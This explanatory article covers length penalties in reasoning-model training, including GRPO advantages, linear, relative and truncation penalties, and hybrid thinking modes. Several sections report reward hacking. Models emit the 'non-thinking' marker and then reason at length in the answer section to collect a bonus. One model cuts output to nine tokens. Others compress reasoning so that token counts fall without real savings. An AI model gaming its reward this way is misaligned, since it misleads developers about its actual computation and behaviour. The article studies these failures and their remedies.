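# Length penalties in AI reasoning: when models look efficient without being efficient

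## What a length penalty rewards and what efficiency means

A length penalty is a term in a language model's training reward that lowers the score of longer responses. Developers use length penalties mainly on reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This reasoning improves the answers, often greatly, but it takes time and money to produce, and a penalty gives the model an incentive to write less of it. The length of a response does not show whether the model computes less or whether its answers stay as good.

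Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A model produces one token at a time, using all the text so far to calculate how likely each possible next token is. It stops when it produces a special token that ends the response. The intermediate reasoning it writes is called its chain of thought. In many reasoning models, a marker separates the response into a thinking section for the chain of thought and an answer section for the reply to the user. Some training rewards treat the two sections differently, so whether a token is penalized can depend on which section it is in.

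### How training makes the reasoning longer

The influential paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model. Its researchers started from a base model and skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions. They gave the model questions in mathematics, programming and logic, and sampled 16 rollouts (complete responses written during training) for each question. Simple rules scored each rollout, giving equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. The reward did not depend on the content or length of the reasoning. During training, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses grew steadily longer as the model began checking its steps and trying alternatives.

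DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each rollout against the other rollouts for the same question. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. If two of four rollouts are right and earn 1, and two are wrong and earn 0, the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. GRPO then makes every token in a rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, within limits that keep each update small. Only reward differences within the group matter. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), for instance, a bonus for short answers worked about as well as a deduction for long ones. If all rollouts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question. And since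 the whole rollout shares one advantage, GRPO treats a decisive step and a pointless repetition in it the same way.

DeepSeek read the growing responses as a sign that the model was learning to think harder. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued that part of the growth may instead come from how GRPO calculates its updates. GRPO usually divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong rollout with an advantage of −1 then contributes −0.001 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, but only −0.0001 if it has 10,000. This penalises each token less in a long wrong answer than in a short one, so wrong answers tend to grow longer. Among right answers, the same division favours short ones. When the team removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers no longer grew progressively longer. The experiments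 in *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also traced much of the extra length to training on incorrect responses. The size of the effect is still unsettled. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that it is modest in GRPO, where the contributions from right and wrong answers roughly balance within a step, and larger in a related method called GSPO.

In a much larger experiment, *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained models with up to a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Early in training, the team added up the contributions of all tokens without dividing by length, so long correct responses carried more weight. In tests on their smaller model, which has 104 billion parameters, responses kept getting longer even on easy questions that the model already solved on the first attempt. Doubling the maximum response length from 16,000 to 32,000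 tokens made the average response nearly twice as long but barely raised the reward. When the team divided by length, responses stayed the same length. This result is hard to reconcile with the analysis by Liu, Chen and colleagues, though the two teams used different models and update rules. Both teams found that responses can get longer without becoming more accurate.

### Why developers penalise length

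Every token takes computation, and later tokens take more than earlier ones. A model produces each new token by relating it to all the earlier ones, so the computation for relating tokens grows with the square of the response length, and the memory that holds them grows in proportion to the length. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, give practical reasons for reducing this computation: lower carbon emissions, shorter waits for the user, and lower costs for the provider, who may otherwise run a service at a loss. When they asked a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters "How much is 1+1?", it wrote more than a page before answering, a habit researchers call overthinking.

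Large developers use penalties to train the models they release. Meta penalized thinking time because it needed to serve billions of users, according to *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). This is a type of compute penalty, which penalizes a model during training for the tokens, time or processing it uses. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model under a length constraint and reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that scores improved when it lifted the constraint. Yet when the constrained model used software tools in settings not included in its training, it still checked its work redundantly and often exceeded its limit of 128,000 tokens. A length penalty can therefore reduce accuracy somewhat and still leave a lot of redundancy.

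### Counted tokens, computation and need

The penalty applies to the number of tokens in part of the response, usually all of it. The developer's bill depends on the total computation the system uses for a request. Whether the user gets a right answer depends on whether the model does as much reasoning as the problem needs. A penalty on tokens is useful only because these quantities often change together, but one can also change without the others.

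Most research measures efficiency by token count. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025), a survey of the field, calls response time the essential goal in real applications, but notes that most studies leave it out because it depends heavily on the hardware, the serving software and the size of the model. Tokens are easy to count and roughly comparable across laboratories. Tang and colleagues likewise measure efficiency as the average number of tokens in correct chains of thought. Token count is a reasonable stand-in for computation when a single model writes a single response, but a poor one when the system runs several copies of the model in parallel or when part of the work never appears as text.

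How much reasoning a problem needs is harder to determine, because the response doesn't show it. The amount depends on both the model and the problem. On MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems, Arora and Zanette found that a 7-billion-parameter model reached about 93% accuracy with some 4,000 tokens per response, while a related model with 1.5 billion parameters used some 5,200 tokens to reach 84.5%. The trillion-parameter model in *Ring-Zero* shows how the amount varies by problem. It was trained to work in several modes, each with its own length limit. In the shortest mode, with responses averaging 2,353 tokens, it solved 82.3% of the 2024 AIME problems. In the longest, with responses averaging 20,817 tokens, it solved 93.2%. On the 2025 problems, accuracy rose from 64.0% in the shortest mode to 91.0% in the longest. Evidently, most of the 2024 problems did not need the longer responses,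 but about a quarter of the 2025 problems did.

Genuine efficiency means reaching the same quality of result with less total computation. Surface compliance means lowering the quantity that the penalty counts without a matching fall in total computation, or by giving up quality that the evaluation does not measure. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) similarly contrasts real compression with "cosmetic brevity". A shorter response alone is not evidence of either. If responses shrink and measured accuracy falls with them, a developer can see that quality was traded for shorter responses and may be glad to accept the trade.

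Surface compliance is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The problem arises because the developer rewards a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. A proxy works as long as it rises and falls with that goal. But training favours the rollouts that score highest on the proxy, and some of those may score well without achieving the goal.

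Length has often been a flawed proxy for quality, mostly because rewards have favoured text that is too long. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds that when the reward comes from a second model trained on human preferences, the most common form of reward hacking is exploiting writing style, above all response length. The second model tends to score longer text higher whether or not it is better. Rule-based rewards have gaps too. Tang and colleagues at first required only that the reasoning appear between two tags, and their model began adding endless garbled text after the answer because the reward didn't require it to stop. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a project on recognising emotions, the scoring ignored synonyms, so the model listed as many emotion words as it could to raise the chance of a match. The researchers added a length penalty to fix this. Length penalties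 are thus often introduced to stop one kind of reward hacking, but they also add a new proxy to the reward.

It is not always clear whether a model has become more efficient or only looks that way. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained to pick the better of two research ideas and rewarded for the right format and the right choice. Late in training, its responses grew much longer and its rewards fell sharply. The output then shrank to nine tokens, just enough for the format and the choice, and the rewards recovered to about their earlier level. The researchers call this a clear case of reward hacking, because the model had stopped reasoning. But if only the choice matters, earning the same reward with nine tokens is a large saving. Which description fits depends on whether the reasoning was part of the intended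 product, for instance because somebody was going to read it, and the reward did not reflect that.

### Three penalties in formulas

The simplest penalty deducts a fixed amount per token. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, write it as follows:

reward = 1 − γ × length, if the answer is correct; 0 if it is wrong

Here length is the number of tokens in the whole response, and γ (gamma) is a small number that the developer sets. Wrong answers earn 0 at any length. With γ = 0.00005, a correct response of 4,000 tokens earns 0.8. A correct response of 20,000 tokens earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, and a longer one earns less. A careless choice of γ can therefore train a model to stop trying to solve hard problems.

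Wrong answers still affect the penalty indirectly, through the group average. Suppose a group has three correct rollouts of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens and three wrong ones. At the same γ, the correct rollouts earn 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the wrong ones earn 0, and the group average is 0.4. The 4,000-token rollout is as long as the average correct one, but it ends up 0.4 above the group average, compared with 0.5 without a penalty. In effect, GRPO compares its length with 2,000 tokens, because the wrong answers incur no length penalty and so halve the group's average penalty. Peng and colleagues attribute the accuracy lost under plain penalties partly to this effect and to the use of one γ for both easy and hard problems. In their test on a model of 1.5 billion parameters, a linear penalty cut the average response on grade-school word problems from 1,683 tokens to 421, and accuracy fell from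 81.2% to 76.1%.

Arora and Zanette compare each correct response with other correct responses to the same question:

reward = correctness × (1 − α × sigmoid(z))

Correctness is 1 or 0. The standardised length, z, is the response's length minus the mean length of the correct rollouts for that question, all divided by the standard deviation of those rollouts' lengths. The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with 0.5 at z = 0. The developer sets the strength, α (alpha), to at least 0 but less than 1. This reward, too, counts the whole output and gives every wrong answer 0. Its advantage over the linear form is that it doesn't penalise the model more for a problem that typically takes 15,000 tokens than for one that takes 500, because it compares each response only with correct rollouts for the same question. A correct answer of any length also earns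 more than 1 − α, so it always beats a wrong one.

Arora and Zanette prove that a model that maximizes this reward is fully accurate, assuming it can represent any pattern of responses and every question has a correct response. No training run reaches this ideal. Their own experiments, like most controlled studies of length penalties, used small models (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and mathematics problems, and the strongest penalty they tried reduced accuracy noticeably more than the milder ones. Later teams have varied the reward. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) drops the sigmoid and gives −1 to any response that runs past the maximum length, so failing to finish counts as worse than being wrong.

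Truncation is the bluntest of the common penalties. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, a project at the chip company NVIDIA, define it by a fixed limit:

reward = 1, if the answer is correct and the length is within the limit; 0 otherwise

Every token in the response counts towards the limit, but below the limit length doesn't affect the reward. A correct answer that exceeds the limit by even one token earns 0, the same as a wrong answer of any length. Early in the team's training of a 7-billion-parameter model, nearly half of the questions produced 16 rollouts that all scored 0, mostly because all 16 exceeded the limit. A group whose rollouts all score the same gives GRPO no training signal. Later, easy questions came to dominate, and in one run responses settled at about 2,000 tokens, even though the limit was 4,000 and the reward didn't favor shorter answers below it. The team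 solved this by discarding questions on which all rollouts scored the same.

The table applies the three designs to correct rollouts of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens.

| Penalty | What it counts | Wrong answers | Rewards for the three rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, γ = 0.00005 | All tokens of the response | 0 at any length | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 |
| Relative, α = 0.4 | All tokens, compared with other correct rollouts | 0 at any length | 0.91, 0.80, 0.69 |
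| Truncation at 5,000 | Whether all tokens together pass the limit | 0 at any length | 1, 1, 0 |

Other designs count only the thinking section, or pay a bonus when the model skips it.

### One example in full

For the relative penalty, the three correct rollouts have a mean length of 4,000 tokens and a standard deviation of about 1,633, so their z values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The sigmoid turns these into 0.23, 0.50 and 0.77. Multiplying them by 0.4 and subtracting the results from 1 gives rewards of about 0.91, 0.80 and 0.69.

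GRPO would convert these rewards into advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Weakening the penalty wouldn't change these advantages. With α = 0.04, the rewards would be nearly equal, at 0.991, 0.980 and 0.969, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which shrinks by the same factor as the differences between them. Arora and Zanette derive a version of this cancellation, and when they trained a model with the division in place, length and accuracy both dropped sharply. Their own method therefore omits the division and subtracts from each reward the average reward of the other rollouts. In the example this gives +0.16, 0 and −0.16, and a tenth of that at α = 0.04, so the developer can still control how strongly training favors shorter responses.

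If the group also includes a wrong rollout, that rollout earns 0, and the other rewards don't change because only correct rollouts count toward the mean length. The advantages under GRPO become roughly 0.87, 0.56 and 0.26 for the correct rollouts and −1.69 for the wrong one. All three correct answers now have positive advantages, with the shortest getting the largest. The 6,000-token answer therefore gets a negative advantage only when the model answers the question correctly every time, or nearly every time, because length is then the only difference left to learn from.

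The 0.91 depends only on the result of the answer check and three token counts. The 2,000-token rollout may have left out a second check that would have found no error, guessed the answer from the look of the question, or taken the same steps as the 4,000-token rollout in clipped notation. The reward is 0.91 in each case, and the update makes all 2,000 tokens more likely, including whichever ones made the response short. Even without a length penalty, a reward for the final answer doesn't depend on how the model reached it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts on science benchmarks, conjectures that models learn to guess and verify because this reward is the same whether they derive the answer or search for it. The researchers have not yet tested that explanation by training a model, but the equal reward follows from the formula. A length penalty makes the problem more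 serious because it gives a higher reward to whichever route is shorter.

The rollout may be shorter for several reasons. The model may have moved part of its reasoning somewhere the penalty does not count. It may have reworded the same reasoning to use fewer tokens. It may have skipped part of the task, such as a check or a special case that the grader does not test. It may have done some of the work in computation that does not appear as text. Or it may have dropped reasoning that the problem did not need.

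## Reasoning written outside the part that is counted

A model can leave its thinking section empty and still reason as much as before by writing the reasoning in the answer section. The best evidence comes from attempts to train models to choose, for each question, between thinking first and answering directly. The training software identified the choice from a single token. Some models learned to produce the token for a direct answer and then write a long chain of thought.

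### How one token sets the label

Researchers call a model that can respond in both ways a hybrid reasoning model. Some hybrid models, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen3, let the user pick the mode. In these experiments, the model had to pick. Ideally, it would answer easy questions briefly and save the chain of thought for hard ones.

The prompt normally ends with a marker that opens the thinking section, and the model writes a second marker to close it. If the model's first token is the closing marker, the thinking section is empty and the software labels the response "non-thinking". It labels every other response "thinking". This method is convenient because the closing marker is already in the model's vocabulary, as *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out. But the label depends only on the first token, so a 200-token direct answer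 and a 10,000-token chain of thought can both be labeled "non-thinking".

An ordinary reasoning model almost never closes its thinking section immediately, so there are almost no non-thinking rollouts to reward. *Learning When to Think* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoThink, a method that adds an ellipsis after the opening marker so that the model sometimes closes the section immediately and sometimes reasons as usual. *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead forces the closing marker to be the first token in half of the training rollouts.

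### Why moving the reasoning earns the most

AutoThink's basic reward has four values.

| Label | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking | +2 | −1 |
| Thinking | +1 | 0 |

The extra point encourages direct answers, and the deduction discourages careless ones. Suppose that a model gets a certain question right 90% of the time after long reasoning, wherever it writes the reasoning, and 60% of the time when it answers briefly. Its average reward depends on what it does:

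- If it reasons in the thinking section, it earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.
- If it closes the section and answers briefly, it earns 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8.
- If it closes the section and then reasons at length in the answer section, it earns 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7.

Reasoning helps on this question, and the reward is rightly higher for ordinary thinking than for a brief answer. But moving the reasoning outside the counted part earns about twice as much reward as either, and it saves no tokens compared with ordinary thinking.

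If long reasoning produces the right answer with probability p, the model's average reward is p when it reasons in the part that is counted and 3p − 1 when it moves the reasoning outside that part. Moving the reasoning therefore gives a higher average reward on any question the model gets right more than half the time. On harder questions, the deduction for wrong answers makes ordinary thinking the better choice.

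This may be why the basic reward does not always produce the hack. When Tu and colleagues used it alone, their model quickly settled into thinking on every question. To keep both modes in use, they added a correction to the first of AutoThink's three training stages. It lowers the reward for whichever mode makes up more than half of a batch. If 80% of the responses use thinking, a correct thinking response gets 0.4 instead of 1, and a wrong one gets −0.6 instead of 0. Ordinary thinking then gets p − 0.6 on average, so moving the reasoning gives a higher average reward whenever p is above 0.2. The correction stabilized training, but with it the hack also raises the reward on many more questions.

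A model can learn to close its thinking early and keep reasoning afterwards without intending to. GRPO reinforces a high-scoring rollout as a whole, so if a few such rollouts contain both an early closing marker and further reasoning, training strengthens both. Reasoning models already combine the two before any such training. In *When to Continue Thinking*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) added a sentence to the prompt saying that thinking was finished, but the model went on reasoning in 42.6% of its responses on AIME 2024 and in 9.4% on the easier MATH500. Across 256 attempts per question, the model solved 73.3% of the AIME problems at least once, but only 46.7% when the team excluded the responses that had gone on reasoning. Some of that drop may come from having fewer attempts left, but the extra reasoning was useful, and a correctness reward will strengthen a habit that raises accuracy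 on hard questions.

### What the trained models did

Gan and colleagues tested the published models from several of these projects, all built on the same 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. On AIME 2024, AutoThink's first-stage model averaged 10,845 tokens in responses labelled non-thinking and 11,976 in thinking ones, so the non-thinking responses were only 9% shorter. They made up 22.8% of all responses. A developer who counted only the thinking section would have recorded a length of zero for each of them, and the average would have been no more than about 9,200 tokens per response instead of the true 11,700 or so.

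In one example, the model was asked about a walker who stops at a coffee shop. It closed the thinking section with its first token, then reasoned at length, using phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and produced the closing marker a second time before giving the correct answer. The response still qualified for the larger reward, even though it contained a complete thinking section after the first closing marker.

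The table gives Gan and colleagues' measurements on AIME 2024, including those for their own method, Thinking-Based Non-Thinking (TNT). Another method, Thinkless, uses a special token for each mode.

| Model | Share of responses labelled non-thinking | Tokens per non-thinking response | Tokens per thinking response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | none | 16,865 | 28.6% |
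| AutoThink, stage 1 | 22.8% | 10,845 | 11,976 | 27.1% |
| AutoThink, stage 2 | 19.0% | 7,870 | 12,777 | 35.0% |
| AutoThink, stage 3 | 13.3% | 4,537 | 10,655 | 34.1% |
| AdaptThink | 44.2% | 4,076 | 11,137 | 29.5% |
| Thinkless | 0% | none | 11,439 | 28.4% |
| TNT | 1.7% | 995 | 8,633 | 37.7% |

The 995 tokens for TNT come from very few responses, since the model almost always used thinking mode on this test. Across five mathematics benchmarks, TNT's non-thinking responses averaged 837 tokens, compared with 5,876 for first-stage AutoThink.

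Gan and colleagues also trained a model with AutoThink's basic reward and tracked the hack as it developed. They measured the share of non-thinking responses that contained words, such as "Wait", that often accompany checking. It rose from 3.9% after 100 training steps to 17.9% after 300 and 94.2% after 500. With their own reward, it was 5.1% after 500 steps. These words are weak evidence on their own, because a model can check its work without them, but the length of the non-thinking responses also rose sharply during training.

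AdaptThink gives models a smaller incentive to move their reasoning outside the thinking section. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a bonus of 0.05 for any non-thinking response. The bonus favors a brief answer only if accuracy falls by less than five percentage points. A model that moves its reasoning loses no accuracy and always gets the bonus, but the gain is small. Zhang, Lin and colleagues checked for the problem and found little of it in their 1.5-billion-parameter model. Marker words appeared in 7.9% of its non-thinking responses, compared with 8.2% when they made the original model skip its thinking section on the same questions. In their 7-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 0.9% to 4.2%, and the average length rose from 341 tokens to 426.

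These averages are far below the 4,076 tokens that Gan and colleagues measured for AdaptThink on AIME 2024, probably because most of the questions behind them were easier. The AdaptThink team tested on 1,319 grade-school problems, 500 from MATH and only 30 from AIME, while Gan and colleagues left out the first two sets as too easy. Reasoning tends to move into the answer section on questions where it helps, so a test made up mostly of easy questions will miss much of this reasoning.

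### How much of the saving was real

Tu and colleagues list reasoning after the closing marker among AutoThink's limitations. AutoThink's second stage returns to the basic reward and allows longer responses, and the third adds a term that favors shorter correct responses, counting both sections. Over five mathematics benchmarks, the final model still averaged only 5,108 tokens per response, compared with 10,633 for the original model, while average accuracy rose from 48.6% to 51.7%. These token totals include both sections, so moving text from one to the other cannot lower them.

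Many of the final model's non-thinking responses were also short. On MATH, the non-thinking responses averaged 1,592 tokens, not far above the 1,256 the original model used when its prompt made it skip thinking, and 90.1% were correct. The thinking responses averaged 5,090 tokens and 56.4% were correct, presumably because the model used thinking for the harder questions.

A model that reasons in the answer section can still use fewer tokens overall if it reasons less. On one problem about rotating a complex number, the original model answered correctly in 3,897 tokens, but incorrectly in 308 when its prompt made it skip thinking. AutoThink's response was labeled non-thinking, which was misleading because it opened with "Okay, so I need to find the point" and reasoned in the answer section. It reached the right answer in 1,013 tokens, about a quarter as many as the original model used with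 thinking.

AutoThink made it harder to turn the model's reasoning off. Forcing the original model to skip its thinking section reduced the average response from 10,633 tokens to 2,528, and accuracy from 48.6% to 37.5%. Doing the same to the final AutoThink model reduced the average only from 5,408 tokens to 4,722, and accuracy from 52.1% to 50.9%. On AIME 2024, the AutoThink model still wrote 8,668 tokens with its thinking section skipped. A user who turned thinking off would have received nearly the same reasoning in the part of the response meant for the answer.

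### Reasoning in the answer section without a bonus

Models can learn to reason in the visible answer even if nobody rewards them for skipping the thinking section. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3 models with thinking switched off. A second language model judged that 92% to 100% of the responses contained reasoning in their visible text. That figure probably overstates the problem, because the only prompt printed in the paper asks the model to reason step by step. The token counts are stronger evidence. On AIME 2024, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used 4,062 tokens with thinking off, while a similar-sized model without a thinking mode used 1,729. Qwen3 was also more accurate, at 24.0% against 6.7%.

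In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) looked for the same drift inside the network. They trained three hybrid models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with thinking switched off, using reinforcement learning and two other methods, and tested them on 120 competition problems. For each original model, they calculated the average difference between its internal activity when thinking and when answering directly. Training had shifted the direct-answer activity toward the thinking pattern. Reversing that shift in nine trained versions that had improved removed between 42% and 79% of the gain in accuracy, while comparable changes in a random direction had almost no effect. Much of the apparent improvement in direct answering was therefore a return to the thinking mode. The estimate covers only one direction of change inside the network, so it may miss other forms of the same drift.

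### Remedies and their weaknesses

**A uniform cap** sets one maximum length for every non-thinking response. Gan and colleagues say AdaptThink was trained with such a cap, although the reward in the AdaptThink paper contains only the bonus and the correctness score. They argue that no single cap suits all questions. For example, a model might hide 600 tokens of reasoning in its answer to an easy sum, while a plain solution to a competition problem might need 1,500 tokens. A cap of 1,000 would allow the hidden reasoning but penalize the legitimate solution. Raising the cap to 2,000 would allow the solution, but also far more hidden reasoning on easy questions.

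**A cap for each question** is Gan and colleagues' alternative. They assume that a model which has already reasoned in its thinking section writes a plain solution afterwards, so the length of that solution shows how long a direct answer should be:

cap = ω × average length of the answer sections in the thinking rollouts for the same question

They set ω (omega) to 2 to allow for normal variation, and use a cap of 1,000 tokens if the group contains no thinking rollouts. As in AutoThink's basic reward, a non-thinking response within the cap earns +2 if correct and −1 if incorrect. Any non-thinking response over the cap earns −2, even if it is correct. For example, if three thinking rollouts have answer sections of 400, 500 and 600 tokens, the cap is 1,000 tokens. A correct non-thinking response with 9,000 tokens of reasoning in its answer section then earns −2, while a correct response with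 the same reasoning in its thinking section earns +1.

In their tests, the method cut the average response over five benchmarks from 12,736 tokens to 5,893 and raised accuracy from 37.0% to 41.0%. Most of the saving came from shorter thinking responses, because the model seldom skipped thinking on the harder benchmarks. The method's weakness is that the cap depends on the output of the model being trained. If the model starts to reason in the answer sections of its thinking responses, the cap rises, and nothing in the reward prevents this. The assumption that these sections contain only a plain solution is already doubtful for the smallest models. In the AdaptThink team's check, the original 1.5-billion-parameter model's answer sections averaged 1,799 tokens even after a full thinking section, and 9.5% contained marker words. That average would set the cap at about 3,600 tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter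 model, the figures were 321 tokens and 0.7%.

**Supervised fine-tuning first** means training the model to imitate examples of both modes before reinforcement learning. In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) gave their model two special tokens, one for a short response and one for a long one, and trained it on a short and a long answer to each question. Reinforcement learning then gave a reward of 1 for a correct short response, slightly less for a correct long one, and −1 for any wrong answer. The trained model used the long mode for 13% of grade-school problems and for every AIME 2024 problem. On the grade-school problems, its average response fell from 1,919 tokens to 624, and its accuracy stayed about the same.

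Of the models Gan and colleagues tested, Thinkless had the cleanest non-thinking responses, averaging 402 tokens. But it gave such responses at most 5% of the time on any of their five benchmarks, so the average is based on few cases. The initial training also required about two million examples, some 50 times the number of problems used for reinforcement learning, and a model with 671 billion parameters to write the long answers. Gan and colleagues say this training reduced accuracy on AIME 2024 to around 10%, but Fang and colleagues report a figure that low only for the short mode. In the long mode, their model scored 30.7%, slightly above the original model.

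The Thinkless reward would still favor long reasoning after the short-mode token, so the protection comes from habits the model learned by imitation at the start. But imitation does not always separate the modes. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a mixture of both kinds of answer, it averaged 2,971 tokens on MATH500 with thinking off, while a model trained only on direct answers averaged 430. A better recipe, which included teaching the thinking mode first and using different questions for the two modes, reduced the length from 1,085 tokens to 585 in a comparison on the same benchmark. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) separates the modes further by giving each its own parameters in part of the network, on the view that shared parameters let one mode interfere with the other.

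Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced two length penalties to address a different problem. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, they trained models at Tencent on open-ended requests, with a second model scoring the answers. The scoring model gave longer answers higher scores, so the answers grew while the thinking sections did not. One penalty begins when the answer is more than 512 tokens longer than the thinking section, and the other begins when the answer passes 1,024 tokens. An empty thinking section followed by 9,000 tokens of reasoning would incur both penalties in full. If 8,500 of those tokens were in the thinking section instead, neither penalty would apply.

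The design therefore keeps reasoning in the thinking section but doesn't shorten it. A model can even reduce the first penalty by padding that section. To save computation, a developer would have to add a penalty on thinking as well, and the fixed thresholds would still be too strict for requests that need a long answer.

**Counting the full response** is the simplest remedy. Li, Duo and colleagues at Xiaomi and Peking University measure the reasoning and the final answer together so that the model cannot gain by "moving reasoning content into an unpenalized final answer". The linear, relative and truncation penalties described earlier also count both, so moving 9,000 tokens across the marker leaves the total unchanged under any of these methods.

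Counting the full response works only if the reward contains no separate bonus for an empty thinking section. AutoThink's third stage counts the full response, but a correct response one standard deviation longer than the average correct one loses only about 0.05 of reward, while the non-thinking label still adds a full point. That may explain why its non-thinking responses on AIME 2024 became shorter but still averaged 4,537 tokens. Counting everything also pushes the model to shorten text that the user needs, such as a long program or a careful explanation, because the penalty treats answer tokens like thinking tokens.

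Most of this evidence comes from models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters working on mathematics. Zeng and colleagues went up to 14 billion, and Li, Duo and colleagues also trained a 30-billion-parameter model. The rewards are calculated the same way at any size, but these experiments do not show how often much larger models move their reasoning outside the counted part. Even when the full response is counted, a model can lower the token count by writing the same steps in a more compressed form.

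## The same reasoning in fewer or different tokens

A model can keep every step of a solution and still write less. It can drop grammar and connecting words, use symbols in place of sentences, or put several steps on one line.

### One derivation in two styles

Suppose a tank holds 40 liters of water. A quarter leaks out, and then someone adds a tenth of what is left. The table shows two ways of working out how much the tank holds now.

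| Inference | Full sentences | Clipped form |
|---|---|---|
| Amount leaked | First, I need to find out how much water leaked. A quarter of 40 liters is 10 liters. | 40/4 = 10 |
| Amount left | That means the tank still holds 40 − 10 = 30 liters. | 40 − 10 = 30 |
| Amount added | Next, someone adds a tenth of what is left, and a tenth of 30 liters is 3 liters. | 30/10 = 3 |
| Final amount | Therefore, the tank now holds 30 + 3 = 33 liters. | 30 + 3 = 33 |
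| Approximate tokens | 68 | 23 |

Each word, number, symbol and line break counts as one token here. Both versions contain the same four conclusions in the same order, but the clipped version uses about a third as many tokens. It also leaves out what each number stands for, so a reader needs to see the question to understand it.

A model can merge the steps further, into the single line "40 × 0.75 × 1.1 = 33", which takes about seven tokens. The intermediate amounts 10, 30 and 3 no longer appear, but the model may still have worked them out without writing them.

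### Whether the saving counts as efficiency

The clipped version can be called efficient because the model runs its whole network once for every token it produces, so 23 tokens need about a third of the computation that 68 do. The provider's costs also depend on the number of tokens rather than the number of reasoning steps. If the answers stay as good, the clipped version meets the definition of genuine efficiency.

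The reasoning, however, hasn't changed. A model that used to check an easy sum five times in full sentences may now check it five times in notation. A developer who added the penalty to reduce overthinking would see shorter responses and might wrongly conclude that the model had learned when to stop. Clipped text is also harder to read. If people are supposed to read the reasoning, that is a loss of quality that an accuracy score doesn't measure, and the saving is partly surface compliance.

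If accuracy holds up, writing the same reasoning in a clipped style can lower the cost of running a model. But the savings don't show that the model has become any better at judging how much reasoning a problem needs.

### Length and accuracy across 31 instructions

In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) tested whether a model stays accurate when it changes its style. They gave chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta 31 instructions for solving three sets of mathematics problems. Some instructions set a style, such as bullet points, equations only, Chinese, or no spaces. Others set a maximum number of words, letters, tokens or steps. The table gives results for two models on a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions.

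| Instruction | GPT-4o, tokens | GPT-4o, accuracy | Llama 3.3 70B, tokens | Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 585 | 80.8% | 551 | 74.4% |
| Be concise | 415 | 80.4% | 442 | 76.6% |
| Abbreviate words | 275 | 74.2% | 327 | 70.2% |
| Only numbers or equations | 221 | 79.4% | 304 | 63.4% |
| No proper grammar | 189 | 78.8% | 217 | 68.4% |
| Only bullet points | 185 | 75.0% | 193 | 70.0% |
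| Only the final answer | 9 | 41.8% | 20 | 42.6% |

When the models reasoned without proper grammar, GPT-4o used about a third as many tokens and lost two points of accuracy, while Llama lost six points. GPT-4o used more tokens when it abbreviated words than when it dropped grammar, probably because common words often have their own token, while an unfamiliar string such as "Slvng" has to be split into several. Text with fewer characters can therefore use more tokens.

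When Lee and colleagues plotted accuracy against average length, almost all the instructions fell near a single curve, whatever their style. Accuracy rose steeply at first and then flattened. The fit was better for stronger models and easier problems, but even GPT-4o had exceptions, such as its poor result with abbreviated words.

To explain the curve, they propose that each question has a minimum length, which they call its token complexity:

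correct = 1, if length ≥ τ; 0 otherwise

The threshold τ (tau) depends on the question and the model, but not on the style. On one MATH problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right under instructions that led to more than about 53 tokens and wrong under those that led to fewer, with two exceptions. Across all models and problem sets, the rule correctly predicted about 90% to 97% of individual results. These figures somewhat overstate how well the rule predicts, because the researchers chose each threshold to fit the same results it then predicted, and because any question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong fits the rule perfectly.

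The single curve is surprising given the tank example. If success depended only on writing down the right inferences, each style should have its own curve, with clipped answers succeeding at shorter lengths than full sentences. The extra tokens may help because each one gives the model more computation, whatever the word is. Or all short answers may be dense, because a model limited to 50 words drops the same filler as one told to ignore grammar. The researchers didn't count inferences, so their results can't separate these explanations.

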